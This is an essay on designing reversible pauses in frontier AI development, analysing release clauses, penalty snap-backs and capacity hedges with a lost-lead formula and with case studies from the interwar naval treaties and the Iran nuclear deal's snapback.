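# Snap-back clauses and capacity hedges: how to make restraint in AI development reversible

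## What makes a pause reversible, and what a rival's defection costs

Restraint in AI development means choosing to stop or slow AI work that a company or country could otherwise continue. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A developer can restrain all of its research or only one stage of it, such as pretraining, the long initial training in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It can also limit its compute, the computing power (mainly specialised chips) that it uses to train, study and run its models.

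A party that slows down loses ground if a rival defects, either by failing to join the restraint or by joining and then breaching it. Two devices limit the loss. A snap-back clause is a term in a treaty or a company's own policy that restores an earlier state of affairs when a stated event occurs, with little or no new decision-making. A capacity hedge is staff, compute, know-how or money that a party keeps available during restraint so that it can restart work quickly.

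Snap-back clauses and capacity hedges are of little use without each other. A developer gains little from a policy that lets it resume training as soon as a rival defects if its training team has left and another company is renting its chips. Keeping the staff is also of little help if the developer needs four months of argument to establish that it may start again.

### Why nobody wants to slow first

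In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US companies and policymakers fear slowing down alone would give China the lead.

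A rival's defection could threaten safety as well as commercial or national advantage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned in June 2026 that a slowdown by one party could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers kept going (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing down but calls a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, wants society to have the option of restraint but lists unwise concessions to authoritarian regimes among the ways using it could do harm.

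The situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if they had held back. The economist Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*, using illustrative payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other waits, the one that advances gets 3.2 and the one that waits gets 0.6, which is the outcome a country fears when it is asked to slow first.

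If the waiting country detects the cheating in time and restarts, its payoff rises from 0.6 to 1.0, and the cheater's falls from 3.2 to 1.0. With these payoffs, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating worth no more than complying (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 comes to about 2.5). That threshold is surprisingly low, but it applies only to deterrence. A government that cheated anyway would still escape timely detection about two times in three.

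The waiting country must also be willing to carry out its threat to restart. In Gan's main example it is, because its payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. Gan then reruns the game with far higher stakes, so that a race between the two countries carries an 80 percent probability of catastrophe. In that version the leading country would rather stay paused than race, and its threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause. A clause that restarted development without a government decision would also make the threat believable, but it would start a race that the government itself considered a mistake.

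### Release clauses and penalty snap-backs

People use "snap-back" for two different kinds of clause. A release clause frees the restrained party from its own limits, while a penalty snap-back restores sanctions on the party in breach, as in the Iran nuclear deal. The event or finding that activates either clause is its trigger.

Suppose two countries agree to cap the compute they spend on training, one of them lifts its export controls on chips as part of the bargain, and the other then secretly exceeds the cap. Under a release clause, the complying country may also exceed its cap. Under a penalty snap-back, the export controls return, but the complying country stays capped unless the text separately releases it. The penalty keeps the restraint in place and gives the violator a reason to comply again, but the complying country keeps losing ground until the controls start to work. The release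 clause stops that loss sooner but ends the restraint, so a drafter who wants both to pressure the violator and to protect the complying country has to include both terms.

A company acting alone has no sanctions to restore, so any snap-back in its own policy will be a release clause. For example, under the conditional pause that Irving (2026) defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, training resumes if the pause does not lead others to pause. In Gan's model, the injured country also restarts development, and the cheat loses its head start but faces no other punishment.

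### The arithmetic of a lost lead

A lead is how far one developer is ahead of another, measured in months of progress. If the lead is six months, a rival working at its normal speed needs six months to reach the leader's current level.

Suppose the leader is restraining itself and the rival defects. Some time passes before the leader finds out (detection time). More passes while it establishes that the trigger has occurred and resolves to resume (decision time). Then comes the restart time, which runs from the decision to resume until work is back at its former speed. Throughout, the rival makes a month of progress every month, and the leader makes only a fraction *f* of a month, where *f* is the share of its normal speed that it has kept. The gap therefore closes by 1 − *f* each month:

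lead lost = (1 − *f*) × (detection time + decision time + restart time)

If the rival never joined, the count starts on the first day of the restraint. Detection may then take no time, because everyone can see that the rival has not stopped, and most of the delay will probably come from the decision.

Here are two cases, with invented inputs, for a leader that starts six months ahead.

| | Capacity ready | Capacity dismantled |
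|---|---|---|
| Share of normal speed kept (*f*) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Detection time | 1 month | 1 month |
| Decision time | 1 month | 1 month |
| Restart time | 0.5 months | 4 months |
| Lead lost | 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 months | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 months |
| Lead remaining | 4.75 months | 1.2 months |

Most of the difference comes from the restart time. With the half-month restart and its speed still at 0.2, the dismantled developer would lose 2 months instead of 4.8. Raising its speed to 0.5 as well would save only another 0.75 months.

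Detecting a defection a month sooner helps exactly as much as restarting a month sooner, but it may be harder to achieve. Carlsmith points out that research on algorithms is harder to monitor than access to compute. One month is therefore probably an optimistic estimate for detecting a rival that cheats by finding better methods and never starts a conspicuous training run.

Whether a release clause takes effect in time also depends on breakout time, the time a party would need to get from what is permitted to the dangerous capability. The developer with its capacity ready needs 2.5 months from the rival's defection to return to full speed. If the rival's breakout time is two months, the rival has the dangerous capability before then, and the developer's remaining lead of 4.75 months is of little help.

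### How much lead there is to lose

Six months overstates some of the leads that matter. Amodei's November essay describes US frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The full passage adds that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay is a large concession, so he had some reason to understate the gaps.

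If "a few months" means three, a developer that kept its capacity ready is still 1.75 months ahead after a rival defects, while one that dismantled its capacity is 1.8 months behind. Both would still be ahead of a Chinese rival that started 6 to 12 months behind. So a US company can run the same pause fairly safely with respect to China and still lose its lead to a domestic competitor.

A lead also gives a developer time for safety research. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, writes that if nobody can stop the race, a careful developer with a two-month or six-month lead can "burn the lead" on this research before a less careful one catches up. Any months lost to a defector are no longer available for that work. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than one month to burn, in which case even the 1.25-month loss would be more than it had.

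People disagree about how much caution the US lead over China allows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei as saying that the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions, and agrees. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead, and so probably needs an international deal. The two positions are compatible if "reasonable precautions" means slowing down for weeks or months. Over several years, no capacity hedge would preserve a country's lead if its rival kept going at normal speed, because under the formula the country loses 1 − *f* months of lead for every month of slowdown.

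### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes steady speeds, but speeds change, and Gan's model shows that the formula can overestimate or underestimate how long a lead lasts. By the formula, a leader that halts completely with a six-month lead loses it in six months. In Gan's baseline, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, and a halted leader soon has little left to pass on. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research catches up in 4.4 months, because it has more chips than the leader had at the same stage.

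Slowing and stopping also differ more than the formula implies. In Gan's baseline, the follower can never overtake a leader that keeps about 13 percent of its full pace, although the lead shrinks. Under the simple formula, that leader would lose its six-month lead in about seven months. A designer therefore needs to judge whether the rival mostly follows the leader or mostly invents on its own.

Compute keeps growing during a pause even when both sides honour it, so a rival that defects later moves faster. Gan's baseline follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of a pause, 8.61 if it cheats after a year and 5.74 after two. A detection system that takes ten months would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Delay in responding to a breach is harmful for the same reason. If countries restart as soon as they find a breach, cooperation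 in Gan's example remains worthwhile for both until month 18.9. A one-month delay brings that forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay to month 10.9. These dates depend on invented payoffs and monitoring costs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figures.

The formula also assumes that the restarted developer returns to its old speed and stays there. If it returned at 90 percent of that speed, it would lose another tenth of a month of progress every month, however short the restart time.

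Opinions differ widely on whether AI development as a whole would recover from a stop. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a very long failure to restart unlikely because she doubts people would forget about something so valuable. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that progress depends on investment momentum, that markets are easily spooked, and that a pause probably means a long slump. Neither offers much evidence, and both are writing about society at large. wolajacy's mechanism is at least plausible for a single developer, because investors who leave during a pause may not return as soon as it ends and can invest in a rival instead.

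### What a high *f* gives up

The easiest way to keep the lost lead small is to restrain development very little. At *f* = 1, a rival's defection causes no loss of lead, but only because development hasn't slowed down.

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, during which its other research continued, is an example. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay of only 2 to 3 days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Two or three days out of 42 gives an *f* of roughly 0.94. The comparison is loose because the model estimates a distant arrival date, not the speed of progress during those six weeks. Still, it suggests that pausing one stage of training can leave most of a developer's progress unaffected.

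The factor 1 − *f* scales both the delay a pause achieves and the lead a developer loses if a rival defects. Suppose the two developers in the table each plan a 12-month pause. If everyone complies, the one running at half speed delays its own progress by 6 months, and the one running at a fifth of its speed by 9.6 months. If a rival defects at the outset, they lose 1.25 and 4.8 months of lead, respectively. The first developer therefore risks about 0.2 months of lead per month of planned delay, and the second risks 0.5. If the second could also restart in half a month, its risk would fall to about 0.2, even though it would still plan to delay its progress by 9.6 months.

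So a higher *f* reduces the risk only by reducing the restraint in the same proportion, while cutting the time taken to detect, decide and restart reduces the risk without reducing the restraint. Of these three steps, the parties can shorten only the decision through drafting alone, by agreeing in advance what will count as defection.

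## Deciding what counts as defection: the naval treaties of 1922 to 1938

Between the world wars, the main naval powers limited their warships by treaty and included what were then called escalator clauses, which let the limits rise if another country built too much. Britain, the United States and Japan all used these clauses, and their diplomats left a record of how hard it was to agree that a trigger had occurred.

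The drafter of a trigger must choose whether it depends on an act that everyone can observe or on somebody's judgement. Under a 1992 US law on nuclear testing, a test by any foreign state would free the United States to test again, which leaves little to argue about. A trigger such as "a threat to our security" is far more open to dispute. The drafter must also decide whether the clause covers only members that break their promises or also outsiders that never made any, whether the injured party needs proof or may act on suspicion, and whether the clause frees that party from all its limits or only lets it match what the rival has done.

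### A party's own opinion: 1922 and 1930

The Washington treaty of 1922 capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 16 inches. Article XXI entitled a country to a conference if changed circumstances affected its security "in the opinion of that Power" (quoted from the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand). That condition was easy to meet, but the limits stayed in force unless all the parties agreed to amend them.

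The London treaty of 1930, whose text is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, limited the cruiser, destroyer and submarine tonnage of the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but not these limits, so they could build more of these ships without breaking it. Under Article 21, a party that thought an outsider's new construction "materially affected" its security could exceed its limits after telling the other two how much extra tonnage it needed and why. It did not have to prove its claim or wait, and the other two could make a proportionate increase in the same category of ship.

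Britain gave notice in July 1936 that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons, according to the Horowhenua Chronicle's *Old Naval Vessels* (1936). The United States, which had the same limit, "very reluctantly" kept 40,000 tons as well. Japan's destroyer limit was 105,500 tons, so its proportionate share was about 28,000 tons. Japan did not have enough old destroyers to fill that share, and announced that it would keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines.

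Article 21 allowed an increase only in the category that Britain had named. Japan was claiming almost 30 percent more submarine tonnage than the 52,700 tons allowed to each of the three navies. A British official told the US ambassador that the practical consequences were not "very alarming" (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*). The United States suggested that Japan invoke Article 21 in its own right, and by December Japan was prepared to do so (*Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*).

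The stakes were low, because these were old ships and the treaty expired on 31 December 1936, the same day the tonnage limits fell due. But a party that cannot match an increase in kind will want to match it in something else, and the dispute shows that the word "proportionate" leaves unclear whether it may. If two AI developers had capped their training compute and one lacked the chips to use its proportionate increase, it might ask for a looser limit on some other kind of research. The agreement should specify in advance whether that is allowed.

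### A deadline that came too late

Britain, France and the United States signed another London treaty on 25 March 1936, without Japan or Italy. Its text is in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. Article 4 kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and lowered the gun limit from 16 inches to 14. The gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the lower one by the time the treaty came into force, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest.

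On paper, this is close to an ideal trigger. It depended on whether each of five named countries agreed by a fixed date, and the treaty settled beforehand how far the limit would loosen. By January 1937, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had accepted the 14-inch limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships, according to Hull's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Japan declined on 27 March, according to Hansard (1937), the record of British parliamentary debates.

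By then it was too late for Britain to benefit. Matthew Wright, a naval historian writing for Navy General Board in 2018, explains that Britain had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936. Japan would not reveal its answer early, so Britain ordered 14-inch guns for three more ships, on top of the two it was already building. The clause legally released both Britain and the United States, but only the US Navy, with a slightly different schedule and different designs, was able to use it, switching its North Carolina class to 16-inch guns.

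A drafter should therefore work back from the last day a complying party can still change its plans. For an AI developer, that might be the day it must renew a compute contract.

### Departing from the tonnage limit

The gun clause did not change the 35,000-ton limit, although Wright notes that even authoritative books say it did. A separate clause, Article 25, applied if a country outside the treaty "authorised, constructed or acquired" a ship that exceeded the limits. Countries authorise battleships years before finishing them, so this clause could be triggered early.

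A party that wanted to depart from the limits had to notify the others of exactly what it proposed and why. The parties then consulted to keep the departures as small as possible. Three months after the first notice, each party could depart from the limits unless they had all agreed otherwise. The treaty text gives no party a veto, although Wright writes that all the signatories had to agree.

| Clause | Trigger | Delay | What it allowed |
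|---|---|---|---|
| Washington 1922, Article XXI | A party's opinion that changed circumstances affected its security | A conference | Amendments, if everyone agreed |
| London 1930, Article 21 | A party's opinion that outside construction affected its security | None after notice | The increase that party named, and proportionate increases for the others |
| London 1936, Article 4 | A Washington power's failure to accept 14-inch guns by the deadline | None | 16-inch guns for all |
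| London 1936, Article 25 | An outsider's ship over the limits | Three months | Departures from the size and gun limits |
| London 1936, Article 26 | A party's opinion that some other change affected its security | Three months | Changes to that year's building programme |

None of these clauses dealt directly with a member that cheated on battleships. Article 26 would at most have let the others revise their programmes for the year. According to Wright, one reason for caution was that accusing a member of cheating meant accusing it of breaking international law, and nobody had solid enough evidence for that. A non-member with an oversized ship had broken no promise, so in principle a party could invoke Article 25 without accusing anyone.

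### What Japan's secrecy did to the evidence

Each member of the 1936 treaty sent the others its building programme every year, and detailed particulars of each ship at least four months before laying the keel. Japan had no such obligation. The minister for the navy told Parliament that by June 1937 Britain and Japan no longer exchanged any naval information (Hansard). Article 25 therefore depended on facts about Japan's navy, the one major navy whose shipbuilding the members could not see.

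They relied on their attachés, officers posted to embassies to report on foreign forces. In January 1938 the US naval attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan was building two battleships of "considerably greater tonnage than 35,000 tons", according to a NavWeaps history of the intelligence. His British, French and German colleagues guessed 45,000 tons, while the Soviet attaché thought the ships would barely exceed the limit. *Japan's Naval Policy*, on Papers Past, records that a Japanese navy spokesman called a rumour of 42,000-ton battleships "groundless".

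On 5 February Britain, France and the United States asked Japan directly. The British note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), set a deadline of 20 February. Without a satisfactory reply, Britain would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was building or had authorised ships over the limits. Japan refused on 12 February. In its reply, reported in Papers Past's *Details Refused*, Japan complained that the inquiry implied it had violated treaties it had not signed, and said it was illogical to treat silence as proof of oversized ships. An accompanying statement added that a country with a smaller navy could not safely disclose its plans.

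In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, US Secretary of State Hull (1938) wrote on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship over the limits. He thought that Japan's refusal to give information still affected US security. But Article 25 applied only if there was an oversized ship, and a refusal to answer questions did not meet that condition. Britain argued in its formal notice, reported in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, that because Japan would not deny the reports of oversized ships, it had to regard them as "substantially correct". The United States gave similar reasons in its own notice.

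The British and Americans had correctly concluded that Japan was over the limit, but they badly underestimated by how much. The battleships Yamato and Musashi displaced 72,000 tons fully loaded and carried 18.1-inch guns, according to HistoryNet. (The treaty measure leaves out fuel, so the comparable figure is lower, though still far above 45,000 tons.) Wright reports that both countries expected ships of at least 43,000 tons. As late as October 1942, US naval intelligence put them at 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns, and its photo interpreters identified the larger guns only in February 1944. Japan had contributed to the mistake by labelling the guns "special type 40 cm", or about 16 inches.

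Suspicion was therefore enough to establish that a rival had exceeded a limit, but nearly useless for setting a response in proportion to the excess. When a rival is secretive, drafters do better to fix the size of the permitted response in advance, as the gun clause did, or to allow full release from the limits.

Treating silence as guilt is also risky, because a weaker navy that was building nothing forbidden could have given the same reason for secrecy. The inference about Japan in 1938 was correct, but one case is weak evidence of how often such inferences would be correct.

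### What the clauses achieved

After the three months of consultation, Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol on 30 June 1938 that raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches, as Hansard (1938) records. Britain and Germany signed similar terms the same day. The Soviet Union followed on 6 July, and Italy joined the main treaty's protocol in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

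Some restraint survived. Hull's March telegram shows that the United States had wanted no upper limit, and Wright reports that American designers' first sketches for a faster battleship came to just over 49,000 tons. Britain had wanted a limit of around 40,000 tons, partly because 45,000-ton ships would be too wide for its home dockyards. It announced that it would stay at 40,000 for the time being and hoped the other European powers would too. The treaty parties also still had to share a ship's particulars before laying its keel, even if the ship exceeded the old limit.

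The clauses did much less to slow construction. Britain had approved a schedule of ten new battleships two months before the 1936 treaty. By February 1938 Congress was considering an $800 million naval construction bill, and the New York Times' Washington correspondent expected the United States to exceed the limits whatever the consultations produced. The clauses did not deter Japan either. Japanese naval circles responded to the notices by saying that Japan would have to build bigger ships if others did. Japan was already building them in secret, so the release gave it a public excuse. Britain suspended the treaty on 3 September 1939, the day it went to war with Germany, 14 months after the protocol.

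The clauses worked best when countries that still trusted one another used them to loosen their limits together, but they failed to restrain the country that had refused to join.

### Triggers for AI

Battleships take years to build, so the members had time to act slowly. They signed the protocol 145 days after their inquiry of 5 February 1938, and the first Yamato-class ship did not enter service until 1941. In AI, a developer working at half speed would lose 1.5 months of lead during the three months' notice in Article 25 alone. That is more than the total loss in the earlier example of a developer that had kept its capacity ready.

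A training run above a set level of compute is the nearest equivalent of a ship above a set tonnage. Outsiders can often see a large data centre and estimate its power use, but they cannot easily tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers. Without monitors on site, they would probably have fair grounds to suspect a run above the limit but a poor estimate of its size, as with ships in 1938. A compute trigger would also miss a rival that relied on better algorithms. Setting the trigger earlier, at chip orders or construction permits, as Article 25 set it at a ship's authorisation, would give more warning but catch many data centres meant for permitted work.

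A trigger based on model release needs no inspectors, because anyone can test a released model. But it comes late, since the developer may already have used the model for months to speed up its own research. A rival that never releases its model will also never set off the trigger.

In 1938 Japan had no duty to answer Britain, so Britain had to draw its conclusions from Japan's silence. An AI agreement can avoid this problem if its members promise to admit inspectors within a fixed time. A refusal is then itself a breach, and nobody has to prove what was in the building. This works only if an honest developer can accept the inspection. One that feared for its trade secrets or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would have much the same reason to refuse as Japan gave, so inspectors should ask only for what they need to settle the question, such as chip counts and records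 of use. Outsiders have made no such promise, so for them the best available substitute is the British method of asking a direct question with a deadline.

The formula for lost lead shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a rival starts a forbidden training run that lasts three months, then tests and uses the model privately for two more before releasing it. The complying developer is working at half speed and can restart in half a month. The inputs are invented, except for the decision time in the last row, which comes from 1938.

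| Trigger | Detection (months) | Decision (months) | Restart (months) | Lead lost (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run above a compute level, with monitors on site | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Model release | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Refused inspection, with a two-week deadline | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A judgement that the rival threatens security | 1 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 3.15 |

A developer with a three-month lead would lose all of it under the release trigger and slightly more than that under the judgement. Refused inspection works best here because the text already specifies what a refusal means, though this depends on inspectors asking within a month of the run's start.

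A rival's failure to join by a set date is the easiest trigger to observe, but the complying party loses ground while it waits. The gun clause left about a year between signature and deadline. A developer that worked at half speed for that year would lose six months of lead before the clause released it. A conditional pause of this kind therefore needs a deadline of weeks, or restraint that begins only once the others have joined.

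A clause can also list several triggers and take effect when the first one occurs, so that a model release triggers it if the monitors missed the training run. Each added trigger makes a missed defection less likely and a false alarm more likely. If the clause frees the parties from their limits, a false alarm ends a restraint that everyone was keeping, so the vaguer triggers are better used to start an inspection than to end the agreement.

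## Making the return automatic: the Iran nuclear deal

In 1938 the naval powers took 145 days to agree how far to loosen their limits. The governments that negotiated the 2015 Iran nuclear deal wanted a penalty that would take effect without such an agreement. If Iran broke the deal, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and Britain used this snap-back in 2025, and more than a year later governments still disagreed about whether the sanctions were in force.

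Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The text is in USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015). The deal's main limits were on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few percent, while bombs need about 90 percent. For 15 years Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of this enriched uranium. It also agreed to rebuild its reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for weapons, and to give more access to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Iran received relief from UN, EU and US sanctions. Six days after the deal was concluded, the UN Security Council (2015) endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which made the snap-back part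 of binding UN law.

### From complaint to restored sanctions

Diplomats call the procedure "snapback". The deal and the resolution together laid out these steps:

1. A party that thought another was breaking the deal complained to the Joint Commission, on which all the parties sat. The commission had 15 days to settle the matter.
2. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days. Alongside them or in their place, a three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion in the same time.
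3. The commission had up to five days to consider the board's opinion.
4. A complaining party that was still dissatisfied could notify the Security Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" of the deal.
5. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member had proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to.
6. If the Council did not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions resolutions applied again in full.

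Without extensions, the whole procedure took at most 65 days. An AI developer working at half speed would lose about a month of its lead in that time.

The fifth step reversed the effect of the veto. A Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. If reimposing sanctions on Iran had required a new resolution, Russia or China could have blocked it alone. Under Resolution 2231, the sanctions returned unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could therefore veto the relief, as Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*. Germany, which has no veto, would have needed a permanent member to use its veto or enough other members to withhold their votes.

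A single power could force sanctions to return, and no other power could block this alone. The complaining government did not have to prove its case, because its own belief was the trigger, much as in the London naval treaty of 1930. Russia and China gave up a great deal by accepting this arrangement, but it was to end after ten years, on 18 October 2025, which probably made it easier to accept.

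The threat that sanctions could return quickly also made the relief less valuable to Iran. IFLR's *Iran sanctions, snapback and grandfathering* points to a clause under which restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts companies had already signed. But White House guidance warned that long-term contracts would get no exemption from US sanctions. A company considering a ten-year investment in Iran had to allow for losing it at short notice. A country that received access to AI chips on similar terms would face the same problem when planning a data centre.

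### What Iran kept in reserve

Iran had its own release clause, a statement in the deal that it would treat restored sanctions as "grounds to cease performing its commitments", in whole or in part.

Iran also kept a large capacity hedge. Before the deal it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Under the deal it could enrich with 5,060 of the oldest type at Natanz, its main site, and keep another 1,044 at Fordow but not use them to enrich uranium. It put the rest into storage under IAEA monitoring. Its scientists stayed at work and could keep testing more advanced centrifuges within limits.

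Other concessions were harder to take back. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015. Under an annex to the deal, it also removed the core vessel of the Arak reactor and filled it with concrete.

| What Iran gave up | What happened to it | What Iran needed to get it back |
|---|---|---|
| About 13,000 centrifuges | Iran stored them | Time to reinstall them |
| Most of its enriched uranium | Iran shipped it abroad or diluted it | Months of enrichment |
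| The Arak core vessel | Iran filled it with concrete | A new core |

The US government estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Building the bomb itself would take longer.

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although Iran was complying. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for another year. It then began to exceed them in announced steps, arguing that the remaining parties had not preserved the benefits it had bargained for. IAEA reports document these steps.

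| Date | Iran's enrichment |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds the 300-kilogram and 3.67 percent limits |
| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2021 | Starts enriching to 20 percent |
| April 2021 | Starts enriching to 60 percent |
| November 2022 | Has 62 kg at 60 percent |
| November 2023 | Has 128 kg |
| November 2024 | Has 182 kg |
| June 2025 | Has 441 kg |

This pace depended more on politics than on engineering. In 2019 Iran spaced its steps about two months apart to pressure the Europeans, but in April 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent within days of announcing the decision. Its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew by about 5 kilograms a month between November 2022 and November 2024, and then by more than 30 kilograms a month until June 2025. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that breakout time had fallen from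 about 12 months to about 12 days. At the Security Council in December 2025, a French diplomat said that the stockpile, if enriched further, would be enough for 10 nuclear devices (Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025)).

The hedge clearly let Iran restart quickly. But it did not bring the sanctions relief Iran wanted, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the plants that gave Iran its leverage. The Arak vessel is an example of a more durable limit. A drafter who wants restraint to outlast a dispute should ask which concessions the other side could reverse by taking equipment out of storage.

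### The American attempt of 2020

The United States was the first to try snapback, two years after it left the deal. In August 2020 the Council rejected a US proposal to extend an arms embargo on Iran due to expire that October. On 20 August the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025). Iran had by then exceeded several of the deal's limits, but the dispute that followed was about whether the United States still had the right to complain.

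Pompeo argued that Resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant in the deal and that no later resolution had changed this. The other parties replied that a government that had stopped participating could not use a participant's rights. The Congressional Research Service considers the wording unclear. The deal has no withdrawal clause, and the resolution does not cover a government that stops carrying out its commitments. "Participants" may have meant the countries that were in the deal in July 2015.

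The Council's Indonesian president wrote that Pompeo's letter had no legal effect. Pompeo declared on 19 September that the sanctions were back. The same day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wrote that most Council members disputed the notice and that he could not act while the matter was uncertain. The United States dropped its claim in February 2021, under President Biden.

The automatic clause still depended on people to accept the notice as valid, put a draft resolution to the Council and restore the list of sanctioned companies and individuals. The Council could have asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but it had no procedure of its own for deciding whether the notice was valid. An AI agreement should name a person or body to decide this within days.

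It should also specify whether a party that leaves keeps the right to trigger the clause. The other parties had a good practical reason to refuse the United States, whatever the wording meant. If a country could leave a deal, withdraw the benefits it had promised and then punish the other side for responding, the clause would reward the first party to abandon the deal.

### The European use of 2025

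France, Germany and Britain (the E3) had stayed in the deal. They opened its dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not notify the Council for more than five years. After the bombing of June 2025, Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA. The E3 offered to extend the snapback deadline by six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. A meeting in Geneva on 25 August ended without agreement (Davenport, 2025, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*), and the E3 notified the Council on 28 August.

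On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against (K24 Digital's *UN Security Council rejects resolution to extend Iran sanctions relief* (2025)), and the other two abstained. The resolution fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without the vetoes. On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending the deal until April 2026 and lost by the same count (Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025)). The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time at the end of 27 September, when it was still evening in New York, so accounts give both 27 and 28 September as the date.

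The clause would have expired three weeks later, and because the process took 30 days, the E3 could not have waited much beyond mid-September to start it. Davenport told Just Security that if the E3 had let the clause lapse, the Council would have been unlikely to put new pressure on Iran unless Iran clearly moved to build a weapon. She also warned that using the clause could push Iran and the United States back towards conflict. The expiry date forced the E3 to choose at a bad time for diplomacy, two months after the bombing.

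The threat to use the clause won the E3 a partial concession. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA reached an arrangement in Cairo to restart cooperation, though the E3 thought it insufficient because it set no dates for access to the bombed sites. The E3 lost this concession when they used the clause. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that, after the sanctions returned, Iran said it would suspend the arrangement.

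The sanctions returned about 75 months after Iran first breached the limits in July 2019, and the automatic process took only one of those months. Snapback removed the need for the Council to decide, but the E3 still had to decide whether to trigger it, and for years they preferred to try to save the deal. All the old resolutions came back together, and according to Just Security's interview, many of the deal's provisions could not work alongside them. The penalty was too large to use for a stockpile slightly over the limit. A smaller one, such as restoring one sanction for one breach, might have been usable in 2019, although it is hard to know whether it would have stopped Iran.

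A complying AI developer could not wait years while the parties hesitated to trigger penalties. An AI agreement with a penalty snap-back therefore also needs either graded steps that the parties would be willing to take early or a release clause.

### Were the sanctions back?

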